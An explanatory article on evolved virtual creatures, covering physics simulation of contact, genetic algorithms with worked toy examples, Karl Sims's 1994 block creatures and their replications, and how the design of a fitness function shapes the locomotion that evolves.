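# Evolved virtual creatures and locomotion from simple fitness functions

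## How movement is evolved in a simulated world

Evolved virtual creatures are simulated animals or robots whose movements, and often bodies, develop through a computer version of natural selection. A researcher builds a world with ground or water, fills it with randomly generated creatures, and measures how well each performs a task, usually travelling as far as possible in a fixed time. The simulation copies the better creatures with slight changes and removes the worse ones. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the descendants often swim, crawl or hop competently, although no one programmed those movements. The best-known examples are the block-bodied creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published in 1994. The idea has since spread through animation, robotics and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial media.

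Researchers evolve creatures in simulation mostly for practical reasons. A modest run of 300 creatures over 100 generations can need 30,000 trials. At ten seconds each, those trials would take more than 80 hours with physical robots, not counting the time to build new bodies. But evolution adapts the creatures to the simulator, so it helps to know what a simulator does.

### One step of the simulator

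A physics simulator divides time into short steps, typically a few thousandths of a second long. At the start of a step it holds the position and the velocity of every joint, and by the end it must produce new ones. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide the work into three routines: the dynamics of the body on its own, the detection of collisions, and the calculation of contact forces. One equation ties them together:

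M·a + b = u + Jᵀf

Here *a* represents the accelerations of the joints, and *M* represents the body's inertia, or how strongly it resists acceleration in its present posture. The term *b* combines gravity and the forces that arise because the parts are already moving. On the right, *u* contains the joint forces that the creature's "muscles" supply, *f* contains the forces at the points of contact, and the matrix *Jᵀ* converts a push at the foot into its effect on each joint. The posture and velocity determine *M*, *b* and *J*, and the creature's control system supplies *u*. Once the simulator has found the contact forces, it can calculate the accelerations.

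Collision detection comes first. For each pair of shapes that touch or nearly touch, the simulator computes the distance between them (negative if they overlap), the point of contact and the direction in which the surfaces face each other. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight common methods in which none gave correct contact information in every test case.

The contact forces must then obey two rules, set out in *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). The ground can push on a foot but cannot pull on it. Under Coulomb's law, the sideways friction force cannot exceed the force pressing the surfaces together multiplied by a friction coefficient. A foot therefore either sticks, slides, or is off the ground with no contact force acting on it.

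In a simulator, walking is mostly a matter of the forces between leg and ground. Suppose a 10-kilogram creature rests on one foot, which presses on the ground with about 100 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.8. If the leg sweeps backward with 60 newtons, the foot sticks and the ground pushes the creature forward with 60 newtons, accelerating it at 6 metres per second squared. If the leg sweeps backward with 120 newtons, the foot slips and the ground pushes the creature forward with only 80 newtons.

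With the accelerations in hand, the simulator moves everything forward by one step of length *h*:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

Starting from rest, the creature whose foot sticks is moving at 0.03 metres per second after one time step of 0.005 seconds, and its body has advanced 0.15 millimetres. A ten-second life takes 2,000 such steps. Too large a time step makes the simulation unstable, and too small a one wastes computing time with no real gain in accuracy, according to *Computation*, the mathematics chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a simulator that many locomotion researchers use.

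Such simulators approximate the rules of contact, because solving them exactly is hard. MuJoCo, for example, treats contacts as slightly soft, so the ground can still push on a foot that is already moving away from it. Le Lidec and colleagues found that some common approximations severely widen the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller from simulation runs on a physical robot. Simulations are also sensitive to tiny numerical differences, which grow as the steps accumulate, especially when feet strike the ground. A creature moves identically each time it runs in the same version of MuJoCo on the same machine, but one that walks ten metres in one version may stumble in the next.

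### The loop between body and controller

The joint forces *u* come from the controller, the function that turns sensor readings into forces at the joints. It is often a neural network, a chain of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function after each, and evolution alters its weights. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a two-legged walker controlled this way. Its network receives 24 numbers: ten distance measurements of the terrain ahead, and readings of the body's angles and of its contacts with the ground. It returns four torques, one for each motor in the legs.

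In each time step, MuJoCo calculates the body's posture and contacts, reads the position and velocity sensors, runs the controller, and then computes the contact forces and moves the body. The controller's output drives the joints, and the resulting movement changes the sensor readings that the controller receives at the next step.

A gait comes from the interaction between the controller, the body and the ground, and is not stored in the controller itself. If the same network controls a heavier body, or the creature walks on ice, the sensor readings change after the first few steps. This changes the forces the network produces, which change the readings again, until the movement may have nothing in common with the original. A controller can also produce a fixed rhythm without using its sensors, and many evolved creatures move this way on flat ground.

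### One generation, with five creatures

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), evolution in any medium requires replication, variation and selection. A genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in the 1970s, repeats all three in a short loop. It copies and varies genotypes, the inherited descriptions, and evaluates phenotypes, the bodies and controllers that the program builds from those descriptions.

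In a toy example with invented numbers, each creature is a box on two legs. The designer makes the legs swing in opposite directions at a steady rhythm and leaves three numbers open: leg length, swing cycles per second, and the angle through which each leg swings. These three numbers are the creature's genotype. The first five creatures have random genotypes.

| Creature | Leg length | Cycles per second | Swing angle | Distance in 10 s |
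|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 1.0 | 20° | 1.9 m |
| B | 20 cm | 2.5 | 35° | 3.1 m |
| C | 45 cm | 0.5 | 50° | 0.4 m |
| D | 35 cm | 1.5 | 30° | 4.2 m |
| E | 25 cm | 3.0 | 10° | 1.2 m |

The program first builds each phenotype, here a box with legs of the stated length and a controller with the stated rhythm, and then simulates it for ten seconds. C takes huge, slow strides and topples at once, while E takes quick, light steps but barely moves forward. The fitness function then reduces each creature's whole simulated life to one number, which the program uses to choose parents. Here that number is the distance from start to finish.

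The next step is selection. The simplest method, truncation, keeps the top few creatures, in this case D and B, and deletes the rest. *The Basics*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, covers less strict alternatives. Roulette-wheel selection gives each creature a chance in proportion to its score, so on any draw D would have a 39 percent chance and even C would have 4 percent. Tournament selection draws a few creatures at random and takes the best of them. Truncation tends to converge quickly but reduces variety.

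Three places in the population are now empty. The program fills one by recombination, or crossover, taking each number at random from one parent or the other. The child, F, gets its leg length and swing angle from D and its rhythm from B. The program fills the other two places by mutation, making altered copies of a parent. G is D with a slightly faster rhythm and a wider swing, and H is B with longer legs. The program then simulates the new population.

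| Creature | Origin | Leg length | Cycles per second | Swing angle | Distance in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | survivor | 35 cm | 1.5 | 30° | 4.2 m |
| B | survivor | 20 cm | 2.5 | 35° | 3.1 m |
| F | D crossed with B | 35 cm | 2.5 | 30° | 0.8 m |
| G | D mutated | 35 cm | 1.6 | 33° | 4.6 m |
| H | B mutated | 24 cm | 2.5 | 35° | 3.5 m |

The average has risen from 2.2 to 3.2 metres, though no step in the procedure involved any understanding of walking. F failed because a rhythm that suits short legs throws a long-legged body off balance. Traits that work well in each parent may not work well together. G and D now hold the top two places, and G is D's child, so after truncation every creature in the third generation will be descended from D. The short-legged line was still improving when it vanished. Researchers call this premature convergence, when a population settles on one kind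 of solution before the search has explored better kinds.

Real experiments differ from the toy example mainly in what the genotype contains. Many keep the body fixed and evolve a few thousand network weights. Others evolve both the body and the network. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025), each individual has a flat body of small deformable blocks and a network with 1,417 parameters, and a mutation changes either one block or the network.

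If the terrain is random, a poor walker may also get an easy course by luck and become a parent. Risi and his co-authors therefore scored each of their two-legged walkers on its average over 16 courses. The best walker then averaged more than 300 points over 100 new courses, which is the threshold for solving the task. Without the averaging, the best walker reached only about 220 to 230, but the averaging took 16 times as much computation.

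### Fitness, reward and three kinds of search

Fitness is one number for a creature's whole life, while reward in reinforcement learning is one number per time step, and the learner tries to maximize the sum. If the reward at each step is the distance gained during that step, the rewards over a whole life add up to the distance from start to finish. This is the toy fitness function, so in this case fitness and total reward measure the same thing.

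Selecting creatures by total distance can favor different movement than reinforcement learning that rewards the distance gained at each step. Reinforcement learning usually weights later rewards less, multiplying the reward at step *t*, counting from 0, by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one creature lunges 3 metres in its first step and then lies still, while another gains 0.4 metres in each of ten steps. The second travels farther, 4 metres to 3, but with γ at 0.9 its discounted sum is only about 2.6, so the first scores higher. Values of γ closer to 1 reduce this effect.

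A reward at every step also shows roughly when things went well, which a single score does not. But it is hard to work out which earlier action deserves the credit when the reward arrives much later, as it does when a crouch precedes a jump. Evolution avoids that problem by waiting until the end of the life to give a score, but it has difficulty when the score is all or nothing. The thesis *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) includes the case where no member of a population earns anything, so selection has no basis for preferring one over another. Distance is probably such a popular score partly because almost any twitch moves a creature a little, which gives evolution something to compare.

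Three families of method recur in the literature:

- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate individuals, preserves the fitter ones and refills the gaps with mutated or recombined copies.
- An evolution strategy perturbs one list of parameters at random many times over and moves the list toward the perturbations that scored well.
- Reinforcement learning, in the form usual for locomotion, lets a controller (here called a policy) act and collect rewards, and adjusts it so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.

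Some researchers combine evolution with reinforcement learning. In *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026), a genetic algorithm evolves the bodies of soft robots in an outer loop, and reinforcement learning trains a controller for each body in an inner loop. A body's fitness depends on how well its controller has learned to use it.

### Getting stuck, and what counts as emergent

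All three families can end in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. For example, a two-legged creature might keep its left foot in front and drag the right one behind, shuffling 3 metres in ten seconds. Proper walking, with each foot passing the other, would take it 9 metres, but it would have to lift the dragging foot. A mutation that lifts the foot slightly, without also shifting the body's weight to the left, makes the creature fall after 1 metre, and selection discards it. Because small mutations toward walking all do worse than the shuffle, the population fills with shufflers, and later generations only refine the drag. A larger mutation might produce walking directly, but most large mutations produce creatures that fall.

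A distance score measures only how far a body travels, so the gait that evolves, whether a shuffle or a stride, can be called "emergent". Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used the word for simulated bodies that learned to run, jump and crouch on obstacle courses under a simple reward for forward progress. A behavior is emergent, in the more useful sense, when the designer neither specified it nor described it in the score. Surprise is a less useful test because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, it is subjective, and a result that surprises one person may be obvious to another. High knees are not emergent if the score includes points for raising the knees, and a gait's rhythm is not emergent if the designer wires an oscillator into each hip.

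By that standard, little about the toy walkers is emergent. The designer chose their alternating legs. The designer did not choose creature G's brisk, wide stride, and the score rewarded only distance, but the stride also depends on the length of the legs, a controller that can only swing them, truncation having removed the short-legged line, and the flat ground. Other evolved creatures involve far more than three numbers, but they raise the same question of how much of a gait comes from the score and how much from the body, the controller, the search method and the surroundings.

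## Karl Sims's 1994 creatures

In July 1994, at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Karl Sims presented a program in which the genotype determined how many parts a creature had, their shapes, the joints between them and the wiring of the controller. All of these could change from one generation to the next. Earlier researchers had evolved or optimized controllers for stick figures, but the figures were two-dimensional and had hand-designed bodies.

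Sims had studied life sciences at MIT and was artist in residence at Thinking Machines, which built a parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine. He recalled in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, that his job was to show off the computer with simulations and graphics. His creatures addressed a problem in animation. Animators who set every position by hand control each detail, but they struggle to make the motion look physically plausible. If they supply only the forces and let a physics simulator compute the motion, it looks right but is hard to steer. In Sims's approach, the animator gives up some control and defines a measure of success, and a genetic algorithm searches for a body and a controller that score well on it.

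### A body plan in the form of a graph

The genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. A node describes one rigid box, and a connection describes how another box attaches to it. Each node stores the dimensions of its box and the type of joint that links the box to its parent. The seven joint types include a rigid joint, a simple hinge and a ball-like joint that turns in every direction. The node also stores the limits beyond which springs push the joint back, a number called the recursive limit, and a set of neurons.

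A connection stores the child's position on the parent's surface, its orientation and scale, and whether it is a mirror image.

To grow a body, the program starts at a root node and follows the connections, making a new box each time it arrives at a node. Several connections may lead to the same node, and a node may connect to itself, so a single description can produce many parts. The recursive limit sets how many boxes a node produces when it repeats. If a connection is flagged "terminal-only", the program follows it only at the end of the chain, which allows for parts like tails and hands.

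Here is a small invented genotype with three nodes: Trunk, with a recursive limit of 3, Leg, with a recursive limit of 2, and Tail. It has five connections:

- Trunk to Trunk, on the rear face, at 80 percent scale
- Trunk to Leg, on the left side
- Trunk to Leg again, mirrored onto the right side
- Trunk to Tail, on the rear face, terminal-only
- Leg to Leg, at the far end

The program first makes a trunk box, say 30 centimetres long. It follows the left-hand connection to make an upper leg, then follows Leg's connection to itself to make a lower leg. It stops there because Leg has reached its limit of two boxes. The mirrored connection produces the same leg on the right. The program then follows Trunk's connection to itself to make a second trunk box, 24 centimetres long, and then a third of about 19 centimetres, each with its own pair of smaller legs. Trunk has now reached its limit, so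 the terminal-only connection takes effect and adds a tail to the last box. The finished creature is tapering and six-legged, with three boxes for the trunk, twelve for the legs and one for the tail, making 16 in all.

Small mutations to such a genotype have large, coordinated effects. A mutation that lengthens the Leg box by a tenth lengthens all twelve leg boxes. One that raises Trunk's recursive limit from 3 to 4 adds a trunk segment with two jointed legs, five boxes in all.

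The body also depends on the details of the growth procedure. Sanders (2000), in *Evolving Locomotion Controllers for Virtual Creatures*, used a genotype modelled on Sims's for creatures made of masses and springs, and published the procedure step by step. In his version, a node makes one more copy after its limit reaches zero, and that copy follows only terminal-only connections. The same three nodes and five connections would then grow into 23 boxes, with a fourth, legless trunk segment and an extra joint in every leg.

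### Controllers that grow with the body

Each node also contains a smaller graph that describes the sensors, neurons and muscles of its box. When the program copies a leg, it copies the leg's circuit too, so each leg has its own local controller. Neurons can exchange signals with the parent and child boxes. A creature also has some central neurons that belong to no box and exist only once. They give evolution a way to coordinate the whole body.

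Sims used only three kinds of sensor:

- Joint-angle sensors give the current angle of each joint.
- Contact sensors, one on each face of each box, give 1 when the face touches something and −1 when it does not. They do not distinguish between the ground and another part of the same creature.
- Photosensors give the direction of a single light source, relative to the box they sit in, as three numbers.

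Sims enabled contact sensors on land, and photosensors for the creatures that had to follow a light.

A neuron takes at most three inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and applies one of 23 functions. Eleven do arithmetic and comparison (sum, product, divide, sum-threshold, greater-than, sign-of, min, max, abs, if and interpolate). Six are mathematical curves (sin, cos, atan, log, expt and sigmoid). Four depend on the signal's history (integrate, differentiate, smooth and memory). The other two are oscillators, one producing a smooth wave and the other a sawtooth. Most artificial neural networks use one or two functions throughout. Sims hoped the larger set would make interesting behavior more likely, and he acknowledged that his controllers looked more like computer programs than like typical neural networks.

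The oscillators matter most on the list. An oscillator varies its output even when its inputs are constant, so one oscillator connected to one joint swings a limb back and forth indefinitely. A gait needs this kind of rhythm, and Sims supplied it ready-made. Evolution did not have to discover it, but still had to connect the oscillators to useful joints and tune their timing.

Miconi and Channon, in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, tested how much evolved locomotion depends on the built-in oscillators in Sims's system. They rebuilt the system with the plain weighted-sum neurons of an ordinary neural network, so rhythm had to come from several neurons, sensors and joints acting on one another. Rhythm emerged this way in most of their runs. They traced the working parts of a simple crawler's network and found that the angle at each of its arm's two joints influenced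 the motor at the other, which was enough to keep the arm rowing. Oscillators are therefore not necessary for evolved locomotion, though they probably make it much easier to evolve.

The last element of the controller is the effector, Sims's version of a muscle. Each effector takes one signal, multiplies it by a weight and applies the result as a force at one joint. The maximum force is proportional to the largest cross-sectional area of the two boxes the joint connects. If a creature doubles in every dimension, its muscles become four times as strong, but its mass rises eightfold, so it has half as much force per kilogram. The same rule limits real animals. In Sims's simulation, it kept evolution from simply scaling up a good creature to cover more ground.

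Sims published the full wiring diagram of one swimmer, which paddles with four similar flippers. Its genotype contains eight neurons, three of them oscillators. The grown creature has seventeen, because two of the eight appear in all four flippers and another three appear twice. Sims conceded that it is hard to work out how such a controller works, and that some of its components may do nothing. He saw it as an advantage of the method that the animator can use the result without understanding it.

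Copying circuits along with limbs has a drawback that Sims did not discuss. Miconi and Channon pointed out that a limb and its mirror image have identical connections to their parent, so the parent cannot send them different signals or distinguish the signals they send back, which arrive at the same neuron. In the six-legged creature above, the trunk could not signal a left leg to step while the right leg waits. The two legs can still move differently if their sensors give different readings, for example when only one foot touches the ground. But the arrangement favors limbs that move together, like a swimmer's arms in the breaststroke, over limbs that alternate.

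### Two worlds and four scores

Sims evolved creatures in two environments. On land, there is gravity and a flat floor with friction. In water, there is no gravity, and each moving surface meets resistance proportional to its area and to its speed in the direction perpendicular to the surface. The simulation does not model the motion of the water.

This simple rule for water limits how a creature can swim. Because resistance is proportional to speed, the total push from a stroke depends on the area of the moving part and how far it travels, and hardly at all on how fast it moves. If a heavy creature sweeps a flipper backward quickly and returns it slowly along the same path, the two pushes cancel and the creature gets almost nowhere. To make headway, it has to turn the flipper edge-on for the return or move several parts out of step with one another, as a snake does when it sends a wave down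 its body.

In either environment, the program simulated each creature for perhaps ten seconds and then scored its performance. Sims described four fitness functions.

| Behavior | World | Score | Refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Water | Speed of the center of mass | Distance means the greatest distance from the starting point; speed late in the test counts for more |
| Walking | Land | Speed of the center of mass, ignoring vertical movement | Before the test, the creature settles without friction or muscle force until its center of mass stops sinking |
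| Jumping | Land | Greatest height of the creature's lowest part above the ground | Alternative version: average height of the lowest part over the whole test |
| Following | Water or land | Speed toward a light, averaged over several trials | The light is in a different place in each trial |

None of these scores directly rewards legs, fins or rhythm, and "walking" covers any way of getting across the floor. But the scores include refinements that each block an easy way of earning points. Swimming is scored by the greatest distance from the start, so a creature gains little by swimming in circles. The extra weight on late speed favors continued swimming over a single shove followed by gliding. The settling period stops tall creatures from gaining distance by falling over. Jump height is measured at the creature's lowest part, so it cannot "jump" by lifting an arm.

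The program gave a score of zero, without running the fitness test, to any creature that had too many parts or whose parts overlapped at the start and did not separate in a short trial simulation. It also stopped a test early if the creature was not moving at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

### Breeding graphs

A run usually had a population of 300, of which the best 60 survived each round of tests. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and each survivor had offspring in proportion to its score. The program chose how to produce each child at random, using a single parent 40 percent of the time, crossover 30 percent and grafting 30 percent.

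With a single parent, the program copies the graph and mutates it. It changes some of the numbers in the nodes, usually by a little and in proportion to their current size. It adds one new random node, redirects some connections, and adds or removes others. Finally, it deletes every node that the graph no longer uses, so a new node lasts only if some connection happens to lead to it in the same round. Large graphs have more places where mutations can occur, so Sims lowered the mutation rates in proportion to size, while keeping an average of at least one mutation per graph. Otherwise, the offspring of complex creatures would rarely have resembled their parents.

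To make a child by crossover, the program lines up the nodes of two parents in two rows. It copies nodes from the first parent and switches to the other at one or more points along the row. The copied connections still point to the same places in the row, so one that used to lead to a leg may now lead to something else.

In grafting, the program copies the first parent, picks one of its connections at random and redirects it to a random node of the second parent, along with everything that grows from that node. Suppose the first parent is the six-legged creature, and the program takes the connection that runs from Leg back to itself and points it at another creature's flipper instead. All six lower legs then become flippers in one step. The program sometimes also mutates the children of crossover and grafting, at a reduced rate.

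Under this scheme, a successful creature's descendants quickly take over the population. A survivor that scores twice as high as each of the other 59 gets about 8 of the 240 offspring. If its descendants all inherit the full advantage, the next generation contains 9 such creatures, which then produce about 63 more. The resulting 72 or so creatures fill all 60 places for survivors, and every other line disappears. Real children often lose the advantage, so the takeover is slower in practice, but a run allows 50 to 100 generations for it.

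### Three hours on a supercomputer

Sims reported that a run with 300 creatures and 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor CM-5, then the current model of the Connection Machine. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (1992) gives the machine's range as 32 to 16,384 processors, each running at 32 megahertz, so his run used the minimum number.

The 30,000 ten-second tests in such a run add up to at most about 83 hours of simulated time, and the actual total was lower because the program stopped hopeless tests early. One processor managed the population and handed out genotypes, while the other 31 ran the tests, supplying 93 processor-hours in three hours. Each processor thus simulated a creature at roughly the speed of real time, as Sims reported for most of the tests. According to Tom Ray's *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Sims later said that the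 physics took more than 95 percent of the computing time and was the hardest part of the program to write. By about 2000 such a run no longer needed special hardware. Taylor and Massey completed theirs in four to eight hours on a single PC, as they report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

One shortcut may have influenced which creatures survived. To keep every processor busy, the program started breeding the next generation before the slowest tests had finished, and it left the creatures still being tested out of that round. The length of a test depended on how complex the creature was and how it tried to move, so complicated creatures probably missed more rounds than simple ones, regardless of how well they swam or walked. Sims did not measure this effect.

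### What evolved

The swimming score produced many simple creatures that paddled or wagged a tail. Some runs produced more complex swimmers. A few pulled themselves through the water with specialized sculling limbs, while others used a symmetrical pair of flippers or a row of them. Several long, many-jointed creatures, which Sims called watersnakes, wound through the water in smooth waves.

On land, a surprising number of simple creatures shuffled or hobbled along at fair speed. Some walked a little like lizards, using the corners of their box-shaped parts as feet. Others wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Some moved like inchworms, some crawled or walked on one or more leg-like limbs, and some hopped by raising and lowering a pair of arms.

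Selecting for jumping produced less variety, and Sims reported only simple jumpers. He did not explain why. Perhaps there are fewer ways to thrust upward once than to sustain a gait.

Light following was the most demanding of the four tasks, because the creature had to use its sensors to choose a direction. Some swimmers evolved steering fins that turned them toward the light, and others changed the angle of their paddles as they stroked. Some creatures followed the light reliably, while others followed it from most directions but failed to turn when it was in certain positions. Sims noted that reversing the sign of the photosensor signals makes a creature that follows the light flee from it.

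Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, measured complexity by the number of distinct behaviors a creature has. By this measure, Sims's creatures are simple. The researchers counted one behavior for many of them, including the swimmers, walkers and jumpers, and perhaps up to four for the best light followers. They wrote that in the nineteen years after 1994, several researchers had matched the light followers but no one had clearly exceeded them.

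Sims also took a watersnake that had evolved in water, placed it on land, and let it evolve further. Its descendants evolved to crawl. The experiment is a direct but informal illustration of how surroundings shape a gait. He did not report how many generations the change took, or whether a population that started on land with random bodies would have done as well.

### Many runs, few numbers

Sims found that a population often became nearly uniform, while separate runs of the same task could produce completely different ways of moving. So he ran many evolutions, inspected the most successful creatures from each, and published a selection. Sims (1994) explained in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the creatures in his video also came from many independent simulations. In a few cases he used the results of one run to start another, so some creatures may have evolved for longer than the 50 to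 100 generations of a single run.

The variety in Sims's pictures comes from different runs, and a person chose which creatures to show. That is a reasonable way to present a tool for animators, who need only one good creature, but it is weak evidence about how evolution behaves. Sims did not report how many runs he made, how many failed, or how fast any creature moved.

Miconi and Channon called Sims's account purely qualitative and complained that missing details had made it hard to replicate. In their own replication, they ran the same walking task 15 times. One run never produced an interesting gait, and another started improving so late that its result was still poor at the end. The other 13 reached efficient gaits, but their speeds clearly differed because each run had settled on one type of creature fairly early, such as a crawler, a snake or a bouncer, and then refined it.

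Miconi and Channon's success rate of 13 runs in 15 does not carry over to Sims's runs. Their creatures had no oscillators, which made the task harder, but each run involved about 500,000 tests of 100 simulated seconds. That is more than 160 times the simulated time in one of Sims's runs. With as little simulated time as Sims had, their search might succeed much less often.

The 1994 results also lacked control experiments. Sims did not compare his genetic algorithm with random sampling of the same number of genotypes, or run it without mirrored limbs, grafting or oscillators to see which of them mattered. He did not test his main innovation, evolving body and controller together, against evolving a controller alone. He suggested that an animator who cares about a creature's looks could design the body by hand and evolve only the controller, but he gave no results for creatures made that way.

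## Fitness functions and how much they prescribe

Refinements such as Sims's settling period put a little of the designer's knowledge into the score. Here, a fitness function counts as simple if its designer has built little of the solution into it. A short function isn't necessarily simple. "Travel far" and "copy this recording of a trotting dog" both fit on one line, but the second already specifies the gait.

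### Seven classes of score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys experiments that evolved robot controllers and ranks their fitness functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution they contain. The ranking distinguishes behavioral terms, which measure how the robot acts, such as how often its belly scrapes the floor, from aggregate terms, which measure what it achieves, such as how far it gets, regardless of how.

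| Class | Prior knowledge | How it could score a walker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | How closely the joints follow a recording of a good walk |
| Behavioral | High | Strides taken, marked down for tilting, overloading the motors and scraping the belly |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | At first distance plus leg activity; later, distance covered before hitting an obstacle |
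| Tailored | Moderate | Distance, minus a penalty for downward movement of the torso |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Distance, on ground that gets rougher as the population improves |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Time until a rival catches the walker |
| Aggregate | Very low | Distance |

The behavioral, functional incremental, tailored and aggregate rows describe legged robots from the survey. The other three rows adapt the survey's definitions to walking, because its examples for those categories were not walkers.

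Both detailed and aggregate scores have produced working gaits. The behavioral score in the table gave a real legged robot an efficient gait within 50 generations. A six-legged robot on a treadmill was scored only on distance, and it walked after 23 generations with a population of 30. The robots and controllers differed, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the simpler score works faster. Nelson and colleagues argue that when a detailed score and an aggregate score produce similar behavior, the system with the aggregate score has learned more of that behavior from its surroundings. They also point out that most failed attempts probably went unpublished.

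Designers can also build in knowledge outside the fitness function. One team evolved gaits for Sony's robot dog AIBO, scoring them only on average speed, and the result was 20 percent faster than the best hand-tuned gaits. But evolution set only 12 numbers in a gait program that people had already written. The ranking doesn't count this kind of knowledge, or the choice of sensors, training environment and starting conditions. An aggregate score for a prewritten gait may therefore leave less to evolution than a tailored score for a blank neural network.

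### Causes, effects and what a robot can measure

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place scores along three axes instead of in one ranking:

- Functional or behavioral. A functional score measures the causes of a movement, such as the frequency at which the leg controller oscillates. A behavioral score measures its effects, such as the distance covered.
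- Explicit or implicit. An explicit score has many components, each a constraint that a person has imposed, while an implicit score has few.
- External or internal. An external score needs information that the robot cannot sense, such as its exact position in the room. An internal score uses only the robot's own readings.

The word "behavioral" has nearly opposite meanings in the two schemes. Distance is behavioral for Floreano and Urzelai and aggregate for Nelson and colleagues.

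Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the axes with two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

f₁ = 2 × (match to a chosen leg rhythm) + (distance × belly clear of the floor)

f₂ = (activity of the motors) + (belly clear of the floor)

They expect f₁ to produce efficient, specific gaits, but it may need more generations and a larger population because its constraints make the search harder. The second score, f₂, needs no outside measurement and works on many different robots, but it may produce a robot that dances on the spot. They did not run either experiment.

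A fitness function that rewards only distance traveled is behavioral, implicit, and external. Distance is easy to compute in a simulator, where the program knows every position, but measuring it for a physical robot requires a camera or a treadmill. The explicit–implicit axis is the weakest of the three because it counts a function's components without considering how much each one prescribes. For example, a score for copying a recorded walk has only one component but prescribes the entire movement.

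### One walk, two scores

Suppose a creature has ten seconds to cross a flat floor on two legs. The aggregate score is F = d, the distance in metres. A tailored score is F = d − c × v, where *v* is the torso's average downward speed and *c* is a weight the designer chooses. The penalty is meant to produce a smooth walk. One team used a score of this form for a real two-legged robot. The six creatures below are invented.

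| Creature | Distance (F = d) | Downward speed | F with c = 5 | F with c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7.0 | 0.40 m/s | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Strider | 6.0 | 0.10 m/s | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Shuffler | 5.0 | 0.02 m/s | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Toppling tower | 2.0 | 0.20 m/s | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Twitcher | 0.5 | 0.05 m/s | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Motionless box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hopper gets the highest aggregate score, which is fine if any way of crossing the floor will do. With c = 5 the strider comes first, as the designer wanted. With c = 20 the shuffler comes first, because avoiding a bounce now adds more to the score than travelling an extra metre.

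A first generation of random creatures probably contains nothing better than the tower, the twitcher and the box. The tower wins under plain distance and with c = 5, and its descendants can improve just by growing taller. Sims's settling period removes that option, and Nelson and colleagues note that such a period makes a distance score slightly tailored. With c = 20, the motionless box beats everything that moves, so a penalty meant to improve the final gait can prevent any gait from evolving.

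### When every creature scores zero

An aggregate score can fail even earlier, before any creature succeeds. Suppose creatures earn a point only if they climb onto a high ledge, and one random creature in a million can do it. If the descendants are no better than random creatures, a run of 30,000 tests has about a 3 percent chance of producing a success. Until one succeeds, all the creatures tie at zero, so the program picks parents at random and the population drifts. According to Nelson and colleagues, this "bootstrap problem" is why evolutionary roboticists largely dismissed aggregate scores until about 2000.

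Distance scores mostly avoid the problem, and eight of the ten aggregate-score experiments in the survey concern gaits or other locomotion. For harder tasks, researchers have tried several remedies:

- Incremental evolution starts with an easier version of the task. One team evolved a six-legged robot to walk, then added a second neural network and evolved it to avoid obstacles.
- A fallback score applies only while nobody succeeds. In a team game between wheeled robots, the score counted wins, but if no controller in the population could win a game, it switched to distance travelled.
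- Multi-objective selection keeps the scores separate instead of adding them up. A creature drops out only if another does at least as well on every score and better on one.

*Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* argues for the multi-objective approach because an auxiliary score can guide the early generations and because the approach avoids the premature convergence that summing several terms can cause. Applied to distance and downward speed in the table above, this approach would keep the hopper, the strider and the shuffler without requiring a choice of *c*. It would also keep the motionless box, because no creature scores better on smoothness.

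Nelson and colleagues stress that incremental evolution requires the designer to specify the route to the solution as well as its features, and that for a difficult task there is no guarantee that anyone can work out a good route.

### Sims's system on a PC

When Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, they found that even swimming forward needed extra help to evolve. They used a commercial physics engine and built bodies from cylinders with rounded ends, whose collisions take less computation than those of boxes. They also changed the muscles. Sims's controllers set a force at each joint, while theirs set a target angle and the joint pushed itself toward it. Useful movements evolved much faster with target angles.

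The first fitness function measured how far a creature's center of mass moved during the test. In water, this often selected creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. A single push beats nearly everything else in a random population, so the descendants of these creatures took over, and in many runs no small mutation led from one push to a repeated stroke.

The length of the test can change which creature wins, as an invented example shows. Suppose one creature pushes off at 1 metre per second and then glides. Drag is proportional to the square of its speed and initially slows it by 1 metre per second every second. In a ten-second test it covers 2.4 metres and beats a creature that paddles steadily at 0.15 metres per second, which covers 1.5 metres. In a 50-second test the paddler wins, covering 7.5 metres to the glider's 3.9. Taylor and Massey, whose own tests lasted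 between 10 and 50 simulated seconds, thought that longer tests might have helped in some cases. But longer tests take more computing time, and no finite test guarantees that a creature will keep going afterwards.

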